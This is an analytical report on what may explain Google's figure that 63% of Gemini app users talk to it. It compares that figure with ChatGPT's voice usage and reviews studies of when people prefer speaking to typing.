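Google missed its deadline, and on 20 December 2025 a community manager for the Gemini app announced that the work would continue into 2026 to ensure "a seamless transition" (PPC Land, 2025). On its help page for Android Auto, Google told drivers they could use Assistant until March 2026, but it did not start removing Assistant from phones that month either.

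In early August 2026, Google emailed users the final schedule for removing Google Assistant from Android phones. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* that removal would begin on 4 September and take several weeks. After that, the wake phrase and the power button would open Gemini, and users would be unable to switch back. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* that the removal seemed to be reaching phones widely by 28 September. A day later, Simons (2026) reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* that the option to return to Assistant had disappeared from three phones made by different companies, all running a test version of the Google app. Some Reddit users had also lost the option.

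The compulsory stage began 24 days after Google published the 63% figure, so it can't have contributed to it. Anyone who had already switched had chosen Gemini, accepted a prompt or started using a phone already set to open it. A few people may have switched when they read the August email, but they had only about a week to do so before the announcement.

It is unclear how many people had moved by then. "Millions" could mean five million or two hundred million, and Marquardt's statement was 17 months old when the voice figure came out. To account for even half of Gemini's 630 million voice users, the switch would have had to bring in 315 million people who spoke to it.

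PPC Land makes the stronger claim that part of the app's growth from 450 million users in July 2025 to 650 million in October came from "forced integration", because Google had begun sending Assistant requests to Gemini on phones that had both. That would have moved a lot of voice use to Gemini well before September 2026, whether or not people wanted to switch. But PPC Land doesn't say how many requests or users this involved, or give a source for the claim.

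Data on which phones people use gives some support to the Assistant explanation. Google reported more than 100 million active users on iPhones, and Gizmodo inferred that most of the others were probably on Android, where Gemini often comes pre-installed. The Android total is uncertain because some of the others must use only the website. Assuming exactly 100 million iPhone users out of a billion, the voice share among everyone else would be 59% if every iPhone user spoke to Gemini and 70% if none did. The main cause of the 63% must therefore lie mostly outside the iPhone. This fits the Assistant explanation, but it would also fit other reasons why Android users might speak more.

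Gemini also still gets help from Google Assistant for "certain quick voice actions", according to the privacy notice for the Gemini apps (Google, 2026). Someone who asks Gemini to set a timer may therefore still be using Assistant's software. If Google counts such requests as talking to Gemini, which seems likely, some of the 63% are giving Gemini the same commands they used to give Assistant.

### Gemini Live becomes free

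Gemini Live could have raised the share of Gemini users who use voice by giving people a new reason to speak. When Google launched it in August 2024, it worked only in English on Android and required a $19.99-a-month subscription, so few Gemini users could have started using voice through it. By early October, Google had made Live free on all Android devices, though still only in English, according to Beebom's *Gemini Live Now Available in Hindi and 8 More Indian Languages*.

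More languages followed almost at once. Shaik (2024) reported in *Gemini Live AI assistant now supports a lot more languages* that Live had become available in languages including French, German, Portuguese, Spanish and several from India. Google's *Bringing AI to every Indian across our products*, however, said that Hindi was starting to roll out that day and that eight other Indian languages would follow over the coming weeks.

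In April 2025 Google began letting people show Live something through the camera or share their screen with it. At first they needed a subscription or one of a few recent flagship phones, but PiunikaWeb (2025) reported later that month that the feature was becoming free for everyone with the Gemini app on Android. iPhone users got it free after Google's developer conference in May, according to heise online's *Android and iPhones* (2025). On Android, users hold the power button, tap "Share screen with Live" and start talking, according to Google's instructions. Because the same shortcut opens the assistant, people used to Google Assistant could come across the new feature that way.

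The camera makes speech more useful because the user doesn't have to describe everything. Someone under a sink can point the phone at a leaking joint and ask, "Which way do I turn this?" But Google says only one in five Live interactions involves the camera or screen, so people must have other reasons for most of their Live use. The camera may still have persuaded people to try Live.

The timing only moderately supports this explanation. By August 2026, Live had been free on Android for almost two years, long enough for hundreds of millions of people to have tried it. But that also means much of any increase could have come long before Google said that 63% of users "now" talk to Gemini.

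Many people were also speaking to Gemini before Live was widely available. In October 2024 Google said that more than 40% of Gemini's "Indian language users" were already relying on voice. Live had only just reached India, in English, so most of these people were presumably using the microphone button or the wake phrase in their own language.

The 40% figure is the best evidence that a large voice share doesn't depend on Live, but it can't serve as a starting point for the 63%. It covers people who use Gemini in Indian languages, and Google says more people use voice search in India than in any other country. "Relying on" voice may also mean more than speaking once in a month. The figure also doesn't show that these people came from Google Assistant, since they may have found dictating easier than typing.

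### The redesign of May 2026

Google redesigned the app in May 2026 and called the new design Neural Expressive. Android Authority (2026) reported that it was starting to roll out worldwide on Android, iPhones and the web. The redesign brought Live into the main chat, and Google said it had also rebuilt the microphone feature so that people could talk through a complicated idea "without getting cut off mid-thought".

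Putting Live in the main chat could plausibly have raised the share of users who speak to Gemini, because that share includes people who speak only once. The redesign let people who typed all their questions switch to a spoken conversation without leaving the thread. If 59% of users were already speaking to Gemini and only a tenth of the others tried it after the redesign, the share would have risen to 63%.

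The new microphone probably raised the share of voice users less, although it may have helped those users more. People who had been cut off while thinking were already voice users. Fixing the problem could make them speak more often, which the 63% doesn't measure, or bring back people who had given up on voice.

The redesign reached users less than three months before Google published the figure, so its timing fits the word "now" better than that of Live's free release. But there is very little direct evidence of its effect. Snyder (2026), a technology reviewer, wrote in *I barely use Gemini's chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live interface* that Live had become useful for everyday questions. This shows that the redesign could change someone's habits, but professional app reviewers are much more likely than most people to explore a new feature.

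The figure may also include people who tried voice briefly out of curiosity. Someone who tapped the voice button in July and went back to typing in August would count as a voice user if Google was counting in July. The redesign would then have raised that month's share without creating a lasting habit. Google could easily check whether people who first spoke after the redesign were still speaking three months later.

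### Watches, headphones, cars and speakers

Gemini also spread to devices where people mostly talk because typing is awkward or impossible. Marquardt's March 2025 plan covered tablets, cars, watches and headphones, and included a separate Gemini-based experience for home speakers, displays and televisions.

These devices could have contributed to the 63% only if Google counts requests made on them. The Next Web says the billion users are people who open the Gemini app or its website "and nothing else", which would exclude home speakers. That is a sensible reading of Google's phrase "the Gemini app". But we don't have Google's definition, so the answers below are judgements based on how each device connects to Gemini.

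| Device | When Gemini arrived | Would speaking to it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets | As an option before September 2026, then as the replacement for Assistant | Almost certainly, because tablets run the app |
| Headphones and earbuds | When the paired phone switches to Gemini | Probably, because the phone handles the request |
| Cars with Android Auto | By early 2026 | Probably, because Android Auto runs from the phone |
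| Watches | From July 2025 | Unclear, because a watch has its own version of Gemini |
| Home speakers and displays | From October 2025, with Assistant still in use | Probably not, because they are separate from the phone app |

Headphones, watches and Android Auto would add few new users to the total, since most of their owners already have Gemini on their phones. But all three could lead people who only type to start using voice. Someone who typed to Gemini at work all month and asked aloud for directions once in the car would count towards the 63%.

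Some people may also have kept old voice habits on their paired devices. Sharma reports that when people use Gemini as the assistant on their phone, it also takes over on compatible watches and headphones. A runner who used to ask Assistant for the weather through earbuds could ask Gemini in the same way. The growth of voice on these devices would then be partly a result of the switch from Assistant, and counting the same people under both causes would be wrong.

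PPC Land says that Gemini replaced Assistant on speakers and displays on 1 October 2025, affecting more than 800 million connected devices, but almost a year later Simons wrote that speakers and displays still supported Assistant. Most likely, Google introduced Gemini for homes on that date but left many speakers on Assistant. The 800 million figure comes from a programme for products that work with Google Home, including lights and locks, so it is not a count of speakers that people talk to.

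If Google counted home speakers, they would matter more than any of the other devices, because nearly everyone who uses a speaker talks to it, and a household might use one every day without anyone opening the Gemini app. But including them in a post about the app would be odd, and nothing in Google's wording suggests that it counted them.

### Growth in other languages

Gemini may also have gained users in places where people were already more inclined to speak than type. Google said it supported over 40 languages in March 2025 and more than 70 in May 2026. Some people who speak those languages find typing slow, especially when they have to switch between alphabets.

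The most detailed evidence comes from Southeast Asia. *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia* (Chadha and Saini, July 2026) gives usage data for Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Nearly 70% of prompts there were in native languages, and almost three in four requests came from mobile devices. Chadha and Saini, who both work for Google, argue that people are "bypassing keyboards" because they can use Gemini comfortably in their own languages.

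The data only partly support that argument. Voice, photos and video together accounted for more than 40% of prompts, but voice on its own accounted for only 10%. A spoken question about a photo would presumably fall outside the 10%, so the share of spoken prompts must be between 10% and a little over 40%. This is the closest Google has come to publishing that share, although the data cover just six countries.

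Even so, a large share of Southeast Asian users may speak to Gemini. If 63% of them did, everyone sent the same number of requests, and 10% of those requests were spoken, voice users would speak about 16% of their requests on average. That would fit causes of occasional voice use, such as a long-standing habit of setting timers by voice or a more prominent voice button, better than a widespread move to long daily conversations in Live. The comparison is only suggestive, because Google has not said what share of Southeast Asian users speak to Gemini.

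Growth in Southeast Asia could have raised the global voice share only if the region also came to make up a larger part of the app's users. Chadha and Saini report that active users there more than doubled in a year, but users worldwide also more than doubled in the year to May 2026, so there is no sign that the region grew much faster than the rest. Faster growth in India or elsewhere could still have changed the regional mix of users.

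### Changes that came too late

The new regional dialects can't explain the 63%, because Google was still promising them on the day it announced the figure, as Li reported. They might raise the share later by making people more comfortable with the assistant's voice.

The productivity features that Google added to Gemini Live in August also came too late to explain much. They let people manage their inbox by voice and gave Live access to Daily Brief, a morning summary, and Spark, an agent that completes tasks in the background. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) presents them as a way to delegate work by talking through the day. They had been out for at most ten days when Google published the 63% figure.

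The last voice feature released before the announcement had been out for less than two weeks. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for 29 July describe a dictation tool in the Mac app. The user holds down a key and speaks, and Gemini puts polished text into whatever window is open. The tool worked only in English. Google might not count dictation as talking to Gemini, since the user may be writing an email rather than asking for anything.

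### Which explanation has the best evidence?

The move from Google Assistant comes first because it could most directly have added a very large number of voice users. It brings over people who already speak to their phones, and it applies to the platform that most Gemini users seem to be on. The main weakness of this explanation is that nobody knows how many people had switched before 11 August.

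Live ranks second among the possible causes. It had been free for long enough, and in enough languages, to reach a large part of the user base, and Google's figures show that people use it in several ways. But the Indian data show that voice can be popular without it. Live would rank much lower if Google reported that only a tenth of users opened it in a month.

The redesign is a close third. It came at the right time and reached people who had never looked for a voice feature, but one reviewer's experience is very weak evidence about hundreds of millions of users. Growth in other languages comes fourth, because the best regional data show neither an unusually high voice share nor unusually fast growth. Watches, headphones and cars come last among the changes that arrived in time. They could have led some people who otherwise only typed to use voice, but there are no figures for how many.

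These causes could easily have worked together. A person might say "Hey Google" out of habit, notice the option to share the screen, and later choose Live for a longer question. Google would count that person once in the 63%, so assigning each cause a share of the total would be misleading.

### How could Google tell a moved habit from new demand?

Google would need to compare how often the same people spoke to Assistant and Gemini before and after they switched. Suppose a woman makes ten spoken requests a week to Assistant and two to Gemini. If she makes twelve to Gemini after the switch, she has only moved her Assistant requests there, but if she makes twenty, eight are new. She was already a Gemini voice user, so the 63% would not change in either case.

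The removal of Assistant in September 2026 gave Google a good opportunity to measure, on a large scale, whether Gemini makes people want to speak more. The removal took several weeks, so Google could compare the total number of spoken requests on phones that had just switched with the total on similar phones that still had Assistant. If the order in which phones switched was close to random, a larger total on the switched phones would be strong evidence that Gemini has this effect. If Google started with particular phone models or countries, it would have to allow for differences between those groups.

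People whose phones are too old to run Gemini would make a poor comparison group, even though they kept Assistant. They may differ from other users in income, age and what they use a phone for. They may also be less likely to own a smartwatch or a car that works with Android Auto.

iPhones would be more informative. As The Next Web points out, Google controls no distribution there, so most iPhone users must have gone looking for the app. They also can't have inherited Gemini through Android's power button or a built-in "Hey Google" setting. If nearly as many of them speak to Gemini as Android users do, people probably have reasons to talk to it that don't depend on Assistant. If far fewer do, that would support the moved-habit explanation, though some of the gap might exist because it takes more steps to start talking to Gemini on an iPhone.

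Knowing how people start their spoken requests and what they ask for would also help. Many requests for timers, calls and music made with the wake phrase would suggest that people kept their habits from Assistant. Long questions asked through the microphone button or Live would suggest newer uses, particularly if they came from people who had rarely spoken to Assistant.

These comparisons would be much more useful than a single voice share measured after September. The people who kept Assistant until Google removed it may well have been among its keenest voice users, since some of them thought it handled spoken commands better than Gemini. Moving them to Gemini could raise the 63% even if nobody spoke to their phone more than before.

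## How does Gemini's voice share compare with rival assistants?

A larger share of users probably speak to Gemini than to ChatGPT, going by the companies' own counts. Gemini's rank among all assistants is unknown because no other company appears to have published the share of its users who speak. OpenAI has instead published the number of people who speak to ChatGPT. No comparable figure was found for Siri, Alexa+, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, Claude or Doubao.

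### ChatGPT's 150 million weekly speakers

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* reported that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Voice is ChatGPT's spoken conversation mode, the counterpart to Gemini Live. Dictation turns a single recording into text the user can edit, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. The 150 million therefore includes both people who hold long conversations and people who just want to avoid typing, and Google's 63% probably does too.

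OpenAI did not give a percentage, but its user totals allow a rough estimate that about 15% to 17% of ChatGPT's weekly users speak to it. *Google Gemini Reaches One Billion Monthly Users as AI Assistant Race Accelerates* (Carey, 2026) cites OpenAI's February figure of more than 900 million weekly users. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was close to a billion by the middle of the year.

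This doesn't mean that Gemini's users are four times as likely to speak. Google's figure probably covers a month, not a week, and the difference this makes depends on how often the same people come back. Suppose ChatGPT has exactly a billion users, and 150 million of them speak in any given week:

- If the same 150 million people speak every week, the monthly share is also 15%.
- If all users are equally likely to speak in any week, whether or not they spoke the week before, about 50% speak over 30 days.
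- If nobody speaks in more than one week of the month, about 64% do.

The last case is unrealistic because some people talk to ChatGPT regularly. OpenAI mentions people who practise languages with it or chat to it on their commute. Those who spoke last week are also more likely than others to speak this week, so the real monthly share is probably below 50%. The actual number behind "more than 150 million" could be somewhat higher, but even 180 million weekly speakers would give only 57% in the middle case.

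Gemini's lead over ChatGPT is therefore fairly likely if Google and OpenAI count voice use in much the same way, but they may not. If 200 million of Gemini's 630 million voice users gave it only the short commands they used to give Google Assistant, and Google stopped counting them as voice users, Gemini's share would fall to 43%. ChatGPT might then be level or ahead. ChatGPT presumably has far fewer users who speak only short commands, although The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time* reports that OpenAI staff used the wake phrase "Hey Chat" in a demonstration.

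The 150 million figure may also be out of date. OpenAI published it on the day it began replacing ChatGPT's voice models, so it counts people who were using the old ones. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reports that running costs had fallen enough for OpenAI to offer the new models to free users too. If those users liked them, the number of people speaking to ChatGPT each week could have grown a lot by December.

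### Do OpenAI's usage studies cover voice?

OpenAI's best-known usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, does not appear to report voice use. OpenAI produced it with a Harvard economist in September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, classifies 28.3% of conversations as guidance, 28.1% as writing and 21.3% as seeking information. These topics don't distinguish spoken requests from typed ones.

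OpenAI's later reports also don't separate speech from typing. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down messages by age, country and whether users have typically masculine or feminine names. More recent OpenAI data track users' ages in 111 countries up to June 2026, and a related analysis identifies each user's main language. OpenAI already lets researchers download much of the data, so a monthly count of spoken and typed messages would be easy to add.

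### What does Google's "one in six" figure cover?

Reports disagree about what Google's figure for AI Mode measures. Talk Android's *One Year of AI Mode* (2026) says that more than one in six US searches use voice or images, which would include ordinary Google searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Reveals First AI Mode Usage Numbers After One Year* (2026) applies the figure only to AI Mode searches and adds video to the list.

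The confusion started with Google. Mohan (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that more than one in six "searches in the U.S." use voice or images, and Google repeated the wording in a version for businesses. But the post summarized a longer Google document, *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, which says that more than one in six "AI Mode searches are multimodal (non-text)". A note on that document's last page adds that all the data apply to AI Mode in the United States unless otherwise noted, so Search Engine Journal's reading is correct.

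Just before the figure, the longer document mentions voice, images, video and live spoken conversations with Search, so "non-text" most likely covers all four. A typed question about an uploaded photo presumably counts too. Voice alone could therefore account for anything from a very small share of AI Mode searches to nearly one in six.

Images may well make up much of the total. Google says that AI Mode searches with images have grown by more than 40% a month since launch, while all AI Mode searches have more than doubled every quarter. At exactly those rates, image searches would grow about 57-fold in a year and all searches 16-fold, so the share with images would grow to 3.5 times its size. Google gives no growth rate for voice, so the published numbers aren't enough to confirm the "More Voice Search" in Talk Android's headline.

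The best comparison for Google's US figure of at least one in six for AI Mode is its data on the Gemini app in six Southeast Asian countries, because both are shares of requests. More than 40% of Gemini prompts there used voice, photos or video, over twice the AI Mode minimum. That fits the idea that people speak and show things more to an assistant than to a search page, but differences between the countries could also explain the gap.

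### Why the published figures can't produce a ranking

The figures below come from the companies themselves. None of them measures quite the same thing as another.

| Product | Voice figure | What is counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 63% | Users who "talk directly" to it | Not stated, probably a month; published August 2026 | Google |
| Gemini app, six Southeast Asian countries | 10% | Prompts that use voice alone | Not stated; published July 2026 | Chadha and Saini |
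| AI Mode, United States | More than 1 in 6 | Searches with voice, images or other non-text input | Not stated; published May 2026 | Google |
| ChatGPT | More than 150 million | People who use features such as Voice and Dictation | A week; published July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Siri, Alexa+, Meta AI, Copilot, Grok, Claude, Doubao | No voice share found | | | |

Some of the companies in the last row do publish how many people use their assistants. Meta, for example, reports more than a billion monthly users for Meta AI across its apps, according to Carey, but that total doesn't measure how many people talk to it. Meta AI is built into messaging apps where people are already typing, so its voice share could be low even if its voice mode is very good.

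Even a complete set of voice shares would mostly reflect how each product began. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa started as voice assistants, and nearly everyone who uses a speaker without a screen has to talk to it. ChatGPT and Gemini both began as text boxes. ChatGPT's users had to find voice and choose to use it, while Gemini later took over Google Assistant's power button and wake phrase. A higher voice share for Alexa than for Gemini therefore wouldn't show that Alexa's users like talking more.

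The result would also depend on which devices each company included. For example, an assistant might have 200 million users on home speakers, all of whom speak to it, and another 200 million who use only its phone app, 30% of whom speak to it. The company could report a voice share of 65% for the whole assistant, which would rank it above Gemini, or 30% for the app alone, which would rank it far below.

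Carey makes a similar point about total user numbers, which companies base on different reporting periods, product definitions and ways of distributing their assistants. Distribution matters even more for voice, because an assistant that comes with the phone can be a button press away, while a downloaded chatbot usually has to be opened first.

Comparing only iPhone users would avoid part of this problem, since neither Google nor OpenAI controls the iPhone. Both companies could publish the share of their iPhone users who spoke to the app in a given month. If Gemini had no lead among these users, its overall lead would probably be largely due to Android.

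### Would a survey give a better answer?

No independent survey of whether people speak to chatbots had turned up by early December 2026. In such a survey, users of every assistant could answer the same question. Surveys of how many people use AI don't show whether those people talk or type.

A survey comparing voice use across assistants would need careful wording, because someone who has only typed to a chatbot might answer yes to "Do you talk to an AI chatbot?" It would be better to ask "In the past 30 days, have you asked Gemini anything out loud?" and repeat the question for each of the other assistants. The survey would also need to explain that "Hey Google" may now open Gemini, or some people who use Gemini this way would say they never use it.

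Such a survey could detect a gap as large as the one between 63% and 50% with random samples of 500 Gemini users and 500 ChatGPT users. With voice shares around 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about six percentage points, which is too large to separate 63% from 60%. A survey in one country also couldn't confirm a worldwide figure.

### How Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice differ

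Google and OpenAI both rebuilt their spoken conversation features in the second half of 2026. In July, ChatGPT Voice began using GPT-Live, a family of full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI says GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool.

OpenAI's previous voice model relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so it could interrupt during a short pause. GPT-Live can stay quiet or say "mhmm" while the user thinks, and a mistaken "mhmm" does much less harm than a mistaken answer. But GPT-Live still has to judge whether a pause means that the user wants an answer, and it can get this wrong, so *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* seems to go too far when it argues that full-duplex models make it redundant to guess whether someone has finished.

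GPT-Live also passes harder questions to a separate reasoning model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. It can keep talking while that model searches the web or works through a problem, then bring the result into the conversation. Android Authority's *ChatGPT just got a Gemini Live rival that can actually keep talking* (2026) presented this as an advantage over Gemini Live. The advantage lasted about two months, until September, when Google released Gemini 3.8 Live, which can also talk while it reasons.

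In OpenAI's tests, these changes produced very large improvements over its old voice mode:

| Test | Old voice mode | GPT-Live-1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 45.3% | 84.2% |
| BrowseComp, web searches for obscure facts | 0.7% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement probably comes from the reasoning model in the background. People who held matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes with both systems preferred GPT-Live-1 to the old one 75.7% of the time, which is better evidence that it became more pleasant to talk to. Free users get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, which people preferred to the old mode 69.2% of the time. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with Gemini Live or any other rival.

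Gemini Live had a clear advantage with the camera. GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing, so ChatGPT users who wanted to show the assistant something on camera had to go back to an older voice mode. OpenAI said it was working on adding both features.

The two products are more alike in other ways. Both let people switch between typing and talking in the same chat, can show cards for things like the weather during a conversation, and can hand tasks to background agents, such as Google's Spark. Fortune (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT Voice would let users start several tasks in one conversation and keep talking while agents worked on them. Someone planning a business trip, for example, could ask it to check a calendar, look for flight changes in an inbox and prepare meeting notes.

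### Which one do reviewers prefer?

Older reviews tended to favour Gemini Live's rivals. Tom's Guide's *I almost ignored this voice assistant — until it crushed Gemini Live* gave Gemini Live and Meta AI the same five everyday requests on an iPhone, soon after Meta released its own AI app, and strongly preferred Meta AI. When an Android Authority reviewer asked Gemini Live about a future iPad Mini described in recent leaks, it avoided the question and asked whether he wanted to upgrade from an earlier model. He wrote that ChatGPT's voice mode "blows it out of the water every single time".

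Reviewers disagreed about whether Gemini was behind. When GPT-Live came out in July, Sina's *GPT-Live实测* (2026), a Chinese hands-on review, concluded that ChatGPT had caught up with Gemini and Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, and was stronger in some respects. This implies that the reviewer had previously considered ChatGPT the weakest of the three for spoken conversation. Reviewers ask different questions, often in different languages, and one person's short test is weak evidence either way.

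Calvin Wankhede, who wrote the Android Authority test, returned to the subject in September in an Engadget article, *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice*. Wankhede (2026) wrote that both products sounded more natural than before. His earlier verdict is therefore a poor guide to the current versions, particularly since Google replaced Gemini Live's model twice in the month before the new article.

The underlying models scored almost the same on a benchmark from the same month. On the Speech to Speech Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles, Google's Extended Thinking model got 82.6 and OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra got 81.5, according to Blake (2026) in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*. Few people would notice a difference that small in conversation. The benchmark doesn't cover the app, the phone's microphone or the internet connection, which can also affect the experience.

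Google then announced Gemini 4 Live in early December. It takes 0.39 seconds to start speaking, down from more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026). Blake had reported response cycles of less than half a second for the older model, so the two figures may cover different parts of the delay. OpenAI did not publish response times for GPT-Live at launch.

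Gemini 4 Live also scored 79.6% on the Tau Voice v2 benchmark at its highest thinking level, compared with 65.1% for its predecessor. It already provides the new regional accents in the Gemini app in six markets. For developers, it can monitor a live camera feed and respond when the scene changes, which could help with the failure to speak up that Kim found in an older Gemini model. The new model may well have put Gemini Live ahead of ChatGPT Voice, at least in speed, but every review described here predates it.

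Gemini probably had a higher voice share than ChatGPT in the summer of 2026, even though at least one reviewer had found ChatGPT's voice mode far better than Gemini Live. This is modest evidence that a familiar wake phrase and a button on the phone do more than better conversation to get people to speak to an assistant at least once a month. The quality of conversation may matter more for how long people talk and how often they return, which neither Google's 63% nor OpenAI's 150 million measures.

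## When do people prefer speaking to typing, and who does?

People tend to prefer speaking when they have a lot to say or can't easily use a keyboard, and typing when someone might overhear them or they still need to work out what to ask. Speaking is three or four times as fast as typing on a phone, but people choose based on speed less often than one might expect, partly because an answer takes longer to hear than to read.

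### How fast do people type, speak, read and listen?

The main measurements are several years old, but people's typing and listening abilities have presumably changed less than the software has. For *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), Palin, Feit and colleagues had 37,370 volunteers each copy 15 English sentences on their phones. The volunteers averaged 36.2 words a minute. Most were young and all came from a website that tests typing skills, but a smaller group chosen to match the American population by age and gender was almost exactly as fast. People type about 15 words a minute faster on computer keyboards.

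In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2016), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone in a quiet room, by voice and by keyboard. English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, while Mandarin speakers entered 123 and 43. The researchers were looking for each method's top speed, so everyday speeds are probably lower.

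Copying tests also leave out the time people spend thinking about what to say. In a 1999 experiment that Ruan and colleagues cite, people dictated 13.6 words a minute when copying text and only 7.8 when composing their own. Speech recognition was far worse then, but someone who has to stop and think will still fall well short of 153 words a minute.

Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Ordinary speech is slower, at 120 to 180 words a minute, according to Bragg, Bennett and colleagues (2018) in *A Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*.

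The table covers a 60-word request with a 300-word answer. It assumes that people type 36 words a minute and read 238, and that both they and Gemini speak 150 words a minute.

| How the person asks and gets the answer | Request | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types and reads | 100 seconds | 76 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Speaks and listens | 24 seconds | 120 seconds | 144 seconds |
| Speaks and reads | 24 seconds | 76 seconds | 100 seconds |
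| Types and listens | 100 seconds | 120 seconds | 220 seconds |

Speaking is faster than typing, but listening is slower than reading, so the quickest combination is to dictate the request and read the answer. Typing on a computer keyboard at about 51 words a minute and reading the answer would take 146 seconds, almost the same as speaking and listening.

Whether speaking and listening is faster than typing and reading depends heavily on how long the answer is compared with the request. On a phone, each word of the request takes about 1.27 seconds less to say than to type, and each word of the answer takes about 0.15 seconds longer to hear than to read. Speaking and listening is therefore faster only if the answer is less than about eight and a half times as long as the request, or about 85 words for a ten-word request. If the answer to that request is 300 words long, typing and reading takes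 92 seconds, while speaking and listening takes 124.

Chatbots often give much shorter answers by voice, however. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of whether chatbots step in to protect users, collected 30 replies from each product in each mode. These were the median lengths in the products' own interfaces:

| Assistant | Voice reply | Text reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 44 words | 404 words |
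| Grok | 42 words | 388 words |
| Claude | 76 words | 217 words |
| GPT | 113 words | 118 words |

Hearing Gemini's 44 spoken words would take about 18 seconds, while reading its 404 written words would take 102. A voice user would save time mainly because the reply is about a tenth as long. A short reply may be enough for someone asking how long to boil eggs, but it could leave out a lot when the question is about a medicine. Gemini's voice replies ranged from 13 to 423 words, and replies to everyday questions may have quite different lengths from these.

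Hearing an answer takes longer than reading it mostly because of the voice's speed, and people can understand much faster speech. In Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues' *A Lingering Question Addressed* (2021), listeners understood speech at 270 words a minute without difficulty, and their comprehension fell steeply only at 315. The same people read at 269 words a minute on average. If Gemini spoke at 270 words a minute, the 300-word answer would take 67 seconds to hear, although many people might find that tiring. These calculations don't account for a reader's ability to skip to the useful paragraph.

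### Does the faster method win?

People who can choose between speaking and typing often type. In *Say What?*, Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues (2026) studied 919 students on an introductory programming course in New Zealand, who could type or speak each request to an AI model that produced code. Of these, 813 only typed, 44 only spoke and 62 did both. So 11.5% spoke at least once, which is the definition of a voice user that best fits Google's 63%. The two figures describe very different situations, since the students were doing a short programming exercise and Gemini's users have a whole month in which to speak once.

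In 250 comments analysed in detail, the students were about equally favourable about the speed of typing and speaking, so speed doesn't seem to have put them off speaking. Their opinions of the two methods differed much more on planning and control. On planning, 44 remarks favoured typing and one criticized it, while 6 favoured speaking and 17 criticized it. One student wrote that the real limit was "my thought speed", because typing allowed time to think and to fix earlier parts of a sentence, whereas a spoken request needed planning in advance.

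Amy X. Wang made a similar argument in a New York Times Magazine article that she dictated with the app Wispr Flow. She admired the app's accuracy but considered traditional writing a higher form of thinking, according to Il Post's *Tanti preferiscono parlarci, con le AI* (2026). A few of the students found the opposite, and one said that speaking made them think more about what the code had to do. The students' tasks were also short, and people with a long, loosely formed problem may get more out of talking.

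The quickest combination in the table, speaking and reading, may not be popular. Riegel and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Korkmaz and colleagues in which each participant tried all four pairings of voice and text with a virtual agent. Speaking and reading could be very efficient, but people liked it less than typing and reading, which gave them more control. Google put Live and typed chat in one thread, which makes it easier to mix the two, but this experiment suggests that many people won't do so just to save time.

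Typing becomes more of a burden in a long exchange. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compared AI-led voice and typed-chat interviews, which lasted about ten minutes on average. Typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth turn, much more so than spoken ones, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. A substantial share of people still chose chat when they had the option.

### Busy hands and awkward tasks

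Speech has its clearest advantage when people can't easily use a keyboard. A driver can't safely type or read, so a spoken answer is the only sensible one, even though it's slow. A cook with wet hands can speak and then read the answer from a phone on the counter. Someone carrying a baby may have only one thumb free. Palin and colleagues found that people who normally typed with only their right thumb reached 30 words a minute, compared with 38 for those who used both. At those speeds, a 60-word request takes about two minutes with one thumb and a little over a minute and a half with two. A parent used to typing with both thumbs would probably be even slower with one. This makes it somewhat plausible that busy parents are more likely to use voice for everyday tasks, as Google states, but it doesn't confirm the figure.

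In a 2015 experiment, people using a mobile device spoke more when researchers made its touch controls less efficient, according to *The State of Speech in HCI* (2018), a review of research on speech interfaces.

In *Say It or Grab It?* (2026), 24 people used speech or their hands to rearrange virtual objects and controls in mixed reality, where digital things appear in the room around the user. For complex changes, 21 rated speech better, and for simple ones 23 preferred their hands. Distance was a reason to speak for 18 of them, and doing several things at once also favoured speech. The same reasoning could apply to a phone, although moving a virtual window is not much like asking Gemini a question. Saying "find the photos from Anna's wedding and send the best three to my mother" replaces a lot of tapping, while asking Gemini to turn on the torch replaces one tap.

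That would make speech attractive for the delegated tasks Google is promoting. The widespread use of voice assistants for timers is consistent with this, because a timer takes several taps to set and the person setting it is often cooking.

### Who else can hear?

The presence of other people is probably the main practical reason not to speak. In *SpeechLess* (2026), participants kept diaries about an augmented-reality assistant that accepted a full spoken request, a few words or no speech at all. In 36 of 57 diary responses, they preferred one of the quieter modes for public or routine use. They rated the difficulty of speaking aloud while alone in public at 4.3 out of 7 with full requests and 2.6 with the quieter modes. One person reported getting "some stares". The study didn't compare speech with typing, but typing is the obvious quiet option on a phone.

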